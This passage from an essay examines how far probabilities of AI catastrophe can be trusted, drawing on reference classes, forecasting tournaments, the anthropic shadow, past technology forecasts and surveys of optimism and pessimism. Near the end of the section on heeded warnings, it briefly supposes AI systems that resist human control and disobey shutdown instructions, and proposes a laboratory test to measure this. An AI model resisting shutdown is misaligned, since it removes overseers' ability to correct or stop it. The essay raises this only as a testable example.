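Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class, or set of comparable past cases, gives a usable probability of extinction from AI. They admit that choosing a class always takes some intuition, and that the choice is harder for AI in degree rather than in kind. An insurer's estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, which is accurate enough for insurance. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths.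 Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns.

Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply to today's technology, not to the future systems that worry people.

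A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Physics also helps them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns are future inventions and how people will govern them.

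That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Even so, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

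It might seem sensible to trust whoever has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record on ordinary events reveals little about skill with very rare ones. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first could be expected to have the better Brier score with 95% confidence. (The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened.)

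The trillion depends on mixing a few rare events with a great many ordinary ones. An examiner could instead collect 300 events that the second forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 1% is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is 5%. If none does, the examiner has good reason to think the forecaster exaggerates small risks. This test is feasible, but it wouldn't show that someone who judges floods and coups well can also judge AI.

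Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a government must justify limiting people's freedom with more than a guess. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They do accept forecasts of more ordinary events, such as AI's effects on the economy.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful for policy. One of her reasons is accountability, since people who state probabilities about AI's progress build up a record that others can check. This is a good reason to ask for numbers about the next few years, but a weaker one for extinction, because no one can ever build up a record of forecasting it.

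Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a better case for stating even the doubtful numbers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says that people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. A published figure gives them something to disagree with. He also admits that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures may be too high or too low.

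A reader raised a more damaging objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader agrees that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but says they should also do some if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 3% and 0.38% are not measurements, but doubts about the numbers weaken the case for confident reassurance as much as the case for confident alarm.

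Governments can describe the risk from AI without relying on a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little evidence behind estimates of an AI catastrophe, and recommends expressing uncertainty in other ways alongside them. Similarly, Farah and George could report the whole range of estimates that their reference classes produce. George's would run from 0.5% to 83%, which would at least show readers how little they can conclude from past cases.

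### Why survivors may underestimate the danger

The past cases people know about may also differ from the ones they don't. Flyvbjerg and Bester warn that their own data may have this problem. Governments tend to approve projects that look good on paper, so projects with optimistic estimates are more likely to get built and counted.

Extinction is an extreme case of the problem because nobody can look back on their own species' extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how this could distort estimates of how likely natural disasters are. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

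In a hypothetical set of a thousand planets like Earth, the volcano erupts on 500, and people survive on only 50 of those. On the other 500 there is no eruption and everyone lives. People are left on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, so survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

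The less survivable a disaster is, the worse the distortion. If nobody could survive the eruption, every planet that still had people would have a history without one, however common eruptions were.

This affects a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. In 1983, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider then planned would reach, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated from this that the risk is below one in a billion per year.

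The same reasoning seems to weaken the optimists' favourite statistic, that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Anyone alive to check would find this true, however dangerous past technologies had been. But there are good objections to applying this reasoning here.

Ćirković and colleagues concede that evidence from sources other than Earth's past can avoid the anthropic shadow. Astronomers can estimate the danger from passing stars by looking at the sky, whatever has happened on Earth. Engineers can likewise test AI systems for dangerous behaviour without relying on humanity's survival as evidence. The paper deals mainly with natural disasters over millions of years, and Ćirković and colleagues say that such a long record is generally of little use for assessing dangers that people create.

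The shadow also hides only disasters that leave no survivors. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. If an event had a 50% chance of happening and people had a 99% chance of surviving it, their history would understate its probability by only about 0.5%. The 81 years without nuclear war are therefore fair evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but weaker evidence about the risk of one that would kill everyone. Near misses also leave witnesses, and a long list of them would be a reason to doubt that a clean record means the risk is low.

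People also disagree about whether survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose a planet is equally likely to be safe or so dangerous that its inhabitants had only a 10% chance of lasting until now. One view is that the chance that the planet is safe remains 50%, because the survivors could not have observed anything else. The other view is that the chance rises to 91%, because survival was ten times as likely on a safe planet. Defenders of the second view compare the survivors with a prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad has shot at him. He has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he couldn't have noticed being dead.

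If the second view is right, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers it has already faced were modest, but those dangers don't yet include superintelligent AI.

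## How past predictions about technology have turned out

Old forecasts show whether people saw events coming, which can't be learned from how often those events happened. If forecasters in the 1960s foresaw home computers but misjudged how computers would affect people's lives, readers have a reason to trust forecasts of what AI will be built more than forecasts of how it will affect them.

### How to score a record fairly

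Popular lists of bad predictions are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are, because people collect the ones that sound silly. Some of the predictions aren't genuine. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* points out that a US patent official probably never claimed in 1899 that everything had already been invented. Yet the same page quotes Bill Gates as saying in 1981 that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, which Gates denies. Lists of successes make forecasting look too accurate. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. But people still study Wells because he was unusually good, and counting partly right predictions as successes is generous.

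A fair reviewer of past predictions chooses a source for some reason other than its accuracy and includes every prediction in it. She decides what will count as a success before checking any of them, and asks several people to judge the results independently. She counts vague claims separately, because a reader can interpret them as either right or wrong.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) came close to this standard. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose 17 old documents, 16 of which contained original forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts covering at least ten years and dropped eight, mostly for vague wording. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

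The team checked 435 of the 761 forecasts, and 152 of those, or 35%, succeeded. The other 326 have no verdict, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if they all failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded. The forecasts beat uninformed guessing and were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion.

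### What forecasters got right about machines

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, explains how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight experts separately rated each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included satellite television broadcasts to homes and business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear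 explosives.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected. It is easier to show that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates in the list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have given the first list more than that. Someone who put 92% on each of 100 events, of which 45 happened, would have a Brier score of about 0.47 (lower is better). Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

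Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He thinks this is because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that the extraordinary progress of electronics has misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else changes. The gap between fields matters for AI, which is software but has to work through hospitals, factories and governments to deliver most of what the optimists promise.

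Trends can also mislead forecasters who don't ask what causes the trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. The figure comes from counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that an article had cited for this claim and found that 7% were right.

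One of Kurzweil's wrong predictions was about life expectancy. In 2001, he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People could then expect to have more years left to live with each year that passed. Luu gives the actual rate as about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries preventing early deaths, so, like the trend behind Amodei's hope of 150-year lives, it is weak evidence of how long the oldest people could live.

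Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, so he didn't choose them for their failures. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu left others, such as Alvin Toffler, mostly unscored because their predictions were too vague. But he was the only judge, and he chose the better forecasters he compared them with from memory, which makes that comparison less reliable. Kurzweil graded his own predictions 86% correct, while Luu gave them 7%, and the gap mainly shows how much a score depends on who decides what counts as correct.

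Forecasters have also underestimated new technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites mobile phones and computers as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors. Caslon Analytics reports that the consultancy McKinsey predicted in 1981 that the United States would have fewer than a million mobile phone users in 2001. The actual number was about 130 million.

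### Why effects on people are harder to predict

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared what Americans predicted in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts did little or no better than anyone else.

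Part of such a gap may arise because a prediction about a machine's effects can come true only if the machine arrives. If a machine has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of bringing families closer together if it does, the prediction about families has only a 25% chance of coming true. A stricter test would look only at machines that did arrive. The historian Jill Lepore did something like this, less formally, when she reread *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of predictions from 1968. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* quotes her conclusion that most of the machines now exist, but that most have had consequences "wildly different" from what people expected.

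In NPR's *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago* (2018), Lepore said that the book's contributors, nearly all of them optimists, expected many devices to ease hunger, inequality and political division, but that these devices now seem to contribute to such problems. She gave no count, and her examples vary in strength. She may be right about political division, but the share of people in developing countries who don't get enough to eat has fallen by more than half since 1970, partly because of better farming technology.

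One contributor, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, predicted that a researcher in 2018 would be able to combine people's shopping, school and social security records without leaving his desk. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so, but declined to answer. Pool's later book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compared old forecasts about the telephone with what had happened. People had foreseen the network itself very well. In 1878, two years after he patented the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell described cables that would link homes, shops and factories through a central office.

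The telephone's effects on cities were harder to foresee because it encouraged people to cluster and to spread out. It made skyscrapers practical, since office workers no longer needed messengers to carry every note up and down, but it also let businesses and families move to the suburbs. Forecasters could therefore find evidence for either denser or more scattered cities. Pool thought the best forecasters had understood both the engineering and what customers would pay for.

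Many effects of technology depend on practical details. A commenter on the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships, which people once expected to capture cities and sink navies. Airships were built, but weak frames and wind resistance made them useless for these jobs. The sociologist William Ogburn predicted in 1946 that aircraft would slightly reduce the number of births, because some families would spend money on a plane instead of a child. Few families bought planes, and births rose in the baby boom that began that year.

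The internet is a closer precedent for AI. Elon University has collected predictions about it from 1990 to 1995. Most commentators who discussed these subjects expected the internet to widen people's social circles, build trust and draw them into civic life. Most also expected more attacks on computer networks, free copying of music and text, and closer surveillance by companies and governments. They were right about copying and surveillance. Their prediction about trust looks less accurate, at least in the United States, where the share of people who say that most others can be trusted is lower than in the 1970s and didn't recover as the internet spread. The writer Justin Hall warned in 1995 that people would get more personalised mail from products than from other people, and that companies would use what they knew to manipulate them.

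In a survey by Elon University and the Pew Research Center in 2009 and 2010, 81% of the experts agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence by 2020. Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2020) asked some of them to look back in *Digital Life 2020*. One was the futurist Jamais Cascio, who had disputed the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that the internet was making people stupid. Looking back, Cascio admitted that he and others had considered the internet's effect on knowledge but overlooked its effect on emotions. He said that if Carr asked whether Facebook was making people stupid, it would be hard to argue for "no".

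The forecast about intelligence, which 81% agreed with, belongs with the vague claims rather than the failed ones, because the survey gave no way to measure intelligence and nobody knows how intelligent people would be without the internet. The forecast that the internet would make governments and businesses significantly more efficient and responsive, which 72% agreed with, is also too vague to judge. Rainie calls most of the predictions for 2020 "striking in their accuracy", but he helped to run the surveys, so he isn't an independent judge.

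One exception to the pattern is a 1982 report by the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California. According to Pew Research Center, the report foresaw much of what electronic information would do to society. It was broadly right that people would get information and services through a screen at home, but it wrongly assumed that teletext and videotex, which sent pages of text to television sets, would be in general use by the turn of the century.

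Some facts about society are also easier to predict than others. In Mullins's review, 41% of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 37% for technology, perhaps because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Only 18% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, although many of them used methods that also did badly in other fields.

In a discussion with Karpf and Miller about failed predictions about digital media, Jackson says he thinks optimists and pessimists both go wrong because they neglect politics, economics and the variety of human behaviour. In 2010 the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that social media couldn't support serious protest. The Arab Spring began within months, and optimists then credited the internet with uprisings that activists had spent decades preparing. Karpf adds that futurists rarely ask how people who already hold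 power will respond to a new technology.

A forecaster's claims about what AI systems will be able to do therefore deserve more weight than her claims about how they will change people's lives, unless she has separate evidence for the second. When Altman says that future jobs will feel satisfying, or Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens will lose their influence, they are making the kind of claim forecasters have most often got wrong. A good record of predicting advances in computing lends little support to either claim. The same caution applies less strongly to Amodei's predictions about medicine, because a cure has fairly direct effects once patients can get it.

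### The pessimists' record

Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that it was too late to prevent this. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. Ehrlich later pointed to the many more who had died of diseases that hunger makes worse, but such deaths were already common in 1968 and were not the sudden catastrophe he had described. World population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster.

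The economist Julian Simon thought people would keep finding new supplies and substitutes as resources ran short. In 1980, he challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation. Together the metals lost more than half their real value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

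Unlike most disputes about the future, Simon and Ehrlich's bet had an end date and a clear measure, and the loser had to pay. But it covered only one ten-year period, and metal prices also depend on recessions and agreements between producers. Economists who later checked other ten-year periods found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Simon's victory is good evidence that Ehrlich was overconfident about scarcity in the 1980s, but much weaker evidence that resources always become cheaper.

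In 1995, Simon offered to bet that almost any trend in material human welfare would improve. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 trends, including global temperature, atmospheric carbon dioxide and fish catch per person. Simon refused because these were not direct measures of how well people live, so the two sides never agreed on a forecast to test. He would have lost on temperature and carbon dioxide, which both rose, but he could still have been right that people's lives were improving.

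Predictions of mass unemployment have also failed so far, at least for whole economies. In 1964, a group of American scientists and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machines would soon break the link between jobs and income. By 1980, about 30 million more Americans had jobs than in 1964. Caslon Analytics cites a 1981 forecast by a US government office that email would put two thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. The postal service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981, and the number of letters began its long decline only after 2000.

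Optimists have also misjudged how much people would work. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. Living standards in several rich countries have already risen that much, but full-time workers there still work more than twice as long as he predicted.

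Warnings that a technology would ruin a particular group of workers have been more accurate than warnings of mass unemployment. British handloom weavers feared that power looms would take away their trade, and by one common estimate their number in the cotton industry fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 10,000 in 1860. New jobs elsewhere kept total employment up, but they didn't save the weavers' livelihoods. The past therefore gives more support to a prediction that AI will ruin one occupation than to a prediction that it will put nearly everyone out of work. It is a weaker guide if AI can also do the new jobs.

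Some pessimistic forecasts about health were correct. In 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public and the government noticed the harm. American regulators did not begin phasing out leaded petrol until the 1970s. Over the next two decades, the average amount of lead in young American children's blood fell by more than 80%, though removing lead from food cans and paint also helped. Lead damages children's brains, so the delay did lasting harm to many people.

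People remember the famine and petrol forecasts because one was spectacularly wrong and the other spectacularly right, so they don't show how often pessimists are right. Mullins provides a better comparison because she judged optimistic and pessimistic books by the same rules. Of the forecasts she could check, 12 of 32 from Kahn and Wiener's hopeful *The Year 2000* succeeded, as did 18 of 49 from *The Global 2000 Report*, a gloomy study that the US government published in 1980. Both rates are about 37%. Many of these forecasts were about ordinary matters such as population and output, so the results don't directly compare hopeful predictions with fearful ones. Still, they give neither optimists nor pessimists grounds to claim that they forecast better. Luu similarly found that people who explained everything with one big idea did badly, whether the idea was environmental doom or nearly infinite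 wealth.

### Whether a warning that people heeded was wrong

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to restrict the gases. The layer is now slowly recovering. Because the restrictions helped prevent the disaster, someone who checked only whether it happened would wrongly count the warning as a false alarm.

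Molina and Rowland predicted serious damage to the ozone layer if people kept releasing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and people stopped. A conditional forecast can't be scored as right or wrong when its condition isn't met, but other evidence can show whether it was well founded. Instruments found chlorine from CFCs high in the atmosphere, as the chemists had expected, and the Antarctic ozone hole showed how bad the damage could get. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without restrictions on CFCs, two thirds of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065.

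For a pessimist to claim that a failed warning was heeded, the warning must have said beforehand what would prevent the harm, and people must then have done that, or something similar, on a large enough scale. Ehrlich's warning of famine fails this test, although his supporters sometimes say that it helped to prevent the famine. His forecast was unconditional, since he had said that the famine was too late to prevent. India had also begun planting the high-yield wheat that transformed its harvests before his book came out.

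Even when people act to prevent a predicted harm, it might never have come anyway. In the late 1990s, engineers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare and also had few problems, which suggests that people had exaggerated the danger. The comparison isn't perfect, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use software that others had already repaired.

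The pessimists' overall record can change considerably depending on how a reviewer counts warnings that people acted on and no disaster followed. In an invented example, she collects 20 old warnings. Five of the disasters happened, seven didn't although nobody acted, and in the remaining eight cases people acted and no disaster followed. The pessimists were right 25% of the time if she counts those eight warnings as failures, and 65% if she counts them as successes.

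Leaving out the eight heeded warnings gives 5 of 12, or 42%, but this isn't neutral either. People are more likely to act on well-supported warnings, so leaving those out may remove the pessimists' best work. A better method is to estimate, for each of the eight, how likely the disaster was without action. If three had a 90% chance and five had a 20% chance, they add 3.7 expected disasters, bringing the total to 8.7 out of 20, or about 44%. The reviewer should publish these estimates so that readers who doubt them can substitute their own.

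For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had acted against a danger that wasn't real. They found only four clear false alarms. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists were still unsure about it. This suggests that critics often call a warning false before anyone has shown that it is. The other 84 warnings weren't necessarily right, though, because some of the dangers were still uncertain and the agency favours early action on such dangers.

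Optimistic forecasts can also change what they predict. Luu recalls that the semiconductor industry published a roadmap for how fast chips would improve, and that companies then raced to beat it. The forecast came true partly because people worked toward it, so its success doesn't prove that chips would have improved as fast without it. Suppose an optimist predicts that AI will go well if governments require safety tests. If governments don't require them and AI goes badly, her forecast hasn't been refuted, just as the recovery of the ozone layer doesn't refute Molina and Rowland's.

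Optimists and pessimists can both make their forecasts easier to score by adding an early prediction that should come true whatever people later decide to do. For ozone depletion, that prediction was about chlorine high in the atmosphere. Someone who warns that AI systems will resist human control could predict how often those systems will disobey shutdown instructions in a specified laboratory test by 2028. Developers might then add safeguards that prevent any disaster, but the test result would still indicate whether the warning had merit.

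## Biases towards optimism and towards pessimism

Forecasters are biased, not just inaccurate, when their errors keep going in the same direction. Pessimists about AI often suspect optimists of wishful thinking, and optimists suspect pessimists of dwelling on bad news. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, but mostly by asking people about their own lives and countries, so applying their findings to AI takes some care.

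### Optimism about one's own life

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, the psychologist Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events, such as professional recognition, and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as a stomach ulcer. The members of a group can't, on average, have better chances than the group's average, so the students seemed too hopeful.

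The neuroscientist Tali Sharot studies how optimistic beliefs persist when people learn the facts. In her experiments, volunteers estimate their chance of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate again. In an invented example, a woman puts her risk of card fraud at 40% and learns that the average is 30%. That is good news, and she might lower her estimate to 32%. If she had started at 20%, the same average would be bad news, and she might raise her estimate only to 23%. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, report that people do revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news, for both happy and unhappy events.

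The planning fallacy, which affected Kahneman's curriculum team, is easier to measure because projects eventually finish. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported asking 37 students when they would complete their theses. The students guessed 34 days on average but took about 56. Their average guess for how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible was 49 days, which was still too short. People didn't underestimate how long others would take.

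Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that Weinstein's method can produce his results even when people have no bias. Imagine that 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and everyone knows who they are. The other 95 rightly say that their risk is a little below average, or −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The five rightly say that their risk is far above average, but the highest answer they can give is +3. The group's average answer is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3)/100 = −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody is wrong.

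Small samples add to the problem. If a disease strikes 1% of people, there is a 60% chance that nobody in a class of 50 will get it. In that case, every student could correctly claim a below-average risk.

Both effects depend on the event being rare, so they should reverse when the rare event is a good one. Most people are less likely than average to win a large prize. *Egocentrism and focalism* found this reversal, with people too pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. The paper proposes a different explanation, that people think about their own chances and forget to consider everyone else's. Neither explanation requires wishful thinking, which would have trouble accounting for the pessimistic answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, then looked for optimism that came from people's wishes rather than from statistics, and found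 none.

Researchers still disagree about Sharot's experiments. Critics say her method also creates a bias where none exists, and in 2022 one group reported the same lopsided updating for neutral events, where neither kind of news is good. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a later, failed attempt to repeat that result.

The planning fallacy holds up best against Harris and Hahn's criticism, which applies to studies that compare a group with its own average, because Buehler and his colleagues compared predictions with completion dates. Uneven updating about one's own risks may hold up too. But most forecasts about AI concern the whole world, where even Sharot and her colleagues claim much less. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, found that people also updated unevenly about risks to the population, but that people's earlier beliefs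 could explain this without any bias.

AI companies are therefore most likely to be too optimistic about their own schedules. If their engineers underestimate how long the work will take, powerful AI will arrive later than the companies expect. That would delay the catastrophe Kokotajlo fears as much as the cures Amodei hopes for, and it wouldn't affect which of them is right about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

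### Pessimism about everyone else

Many people are content with their own lives but gloomy about their country. In the US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, 72% of adults said they were doing at least okay financially, but only 42% rated their local economy as good or excellent, and 22% rated the national economy that way. People know their own finances well and learn about the national economy largely from the news, so the gap suggests that the news makes them too gloomy.

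Americans' answers about AI show a similar but smaller gap. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. 16% expected a positive effect on society, and 23% expected one on themselves. These answers could all be reasonable, since a retired teacher, for example, may expect no harm to herself and still worry about her former pupils' jobs.

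Bad news attracts more attention. Claire Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023 on thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. An editor who wants readers therefore has a reason to prefer a story about an AI deleting a company's files to one about an AI saving a clinic's doctors an hour a day.

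Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected surveys that asked whether people had become less kind, honest and decent. People in at least 60 countries thought so, and had for at least 70 years. The Roman historian Livy made the same complaint about 2,000 years ago. Yet when surveys asked people to rate the morality of their contemporaries, the ratings stayed about the same from decade to decade.

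Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together produce the illusion. People hear more about strangers' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, so the present looks bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better. As this explanation predicts, people perceive less decline, or none, when they judge people they know well or the years before they were born.

The ratings may miss a real decline if people's standards fell along with everyone's behaviour. The study also compares the past with the present, whereas a forecast about AI concerns a future in which AI is a new cause of change. The study weakens the pessimistic argument that AI will speed up an existing moral decline, because that decline may not be happening, but it doesn't weaken the argument that an AI might escape human control.

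### Why experts and the public disagree

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024.

| View of the next 20 years unless stated | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
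| AI will benefit me personally (no period given) | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

On some questions, the experts were no more hopeful than the public. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect AI to replace truck drivers, and only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to be good for elections. More than half of each group worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

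The public has since become slightly more worried. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 51% in 2024, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The one-point rise is within the survey's margin of error, but the share expecting fewer jobs rose clearly, from 64% to 71%. Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys with different wording. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

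Comparing the public's 2026 answers with the experts' 2024 answers would be a mistake, because experts may have changed their minds too. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* points out that Stanford University's 2026 report on AI still uses the 2024 expert survey.

The public's fear of AI doesn't seem to come from a lack of understanding. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from a third to about half between 2024 and February 2026, but Americans didn't become less worried. Among adults under 30, who are especially likely to use AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

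Experts may be biased in favour of their own field. Pew recruited its experts from people who had written for or spoken at 21 AI conferences, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to build a career on it. Among these experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall share was 56%, which implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been, the overall share would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%, so the sex of the experts explains little of the gap between them and the public.

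Both groups may be right about whether AI will benefit them personally, since someone who writes AI software may well gain from it while a cashier loses. In their disagreement about its effect on the country, either at least one group is misjudging the odds or the two are using different measures of a good result, but the size of the gap doesn't show which. Experts know more about what AI can do, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting its social effects, which past experts generally predicted no better than anyone else.

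Public opinion about AI also differs between countries. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in the continental European countries surveyed. AI may have done more harm in America, or Americans may hear more about the harm, and finding out which would require measuring the harm itself.

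### What each side stands to gain

Customers and investors pay more for an AI company's products and shares if they believe that AI will soon do a large part of the world's work, and employees who own shares gain from that belief too. Frightening claims can also help a company, because a product that could threaten civilisation must be very powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small rival. A company's warnings are more credible when it gives something up because of them, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model.

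Critics have incentives too. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute relies on donations, and its donors would have less reason to give if they stopped believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Academics and journalists who think AI is overrated sell books and newsletters to readers who enjoy hearing that. Critics who earn nothing from their criticism may still have built their reputations on a prediction, and would lose standing if they withdrew it.

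Some people have acted against their financial interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said, though he could still be wrong.

Commentators often treat a person's motive for making a claim as proof that the claim is wrong. PC Gamer jokes that people who work on AI "would say that, wouldn't they?" Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* tells readers to be very suspicious of anyone who disagrees with its account of who gains from AI, because that person is probably trying to sell them a start-up.

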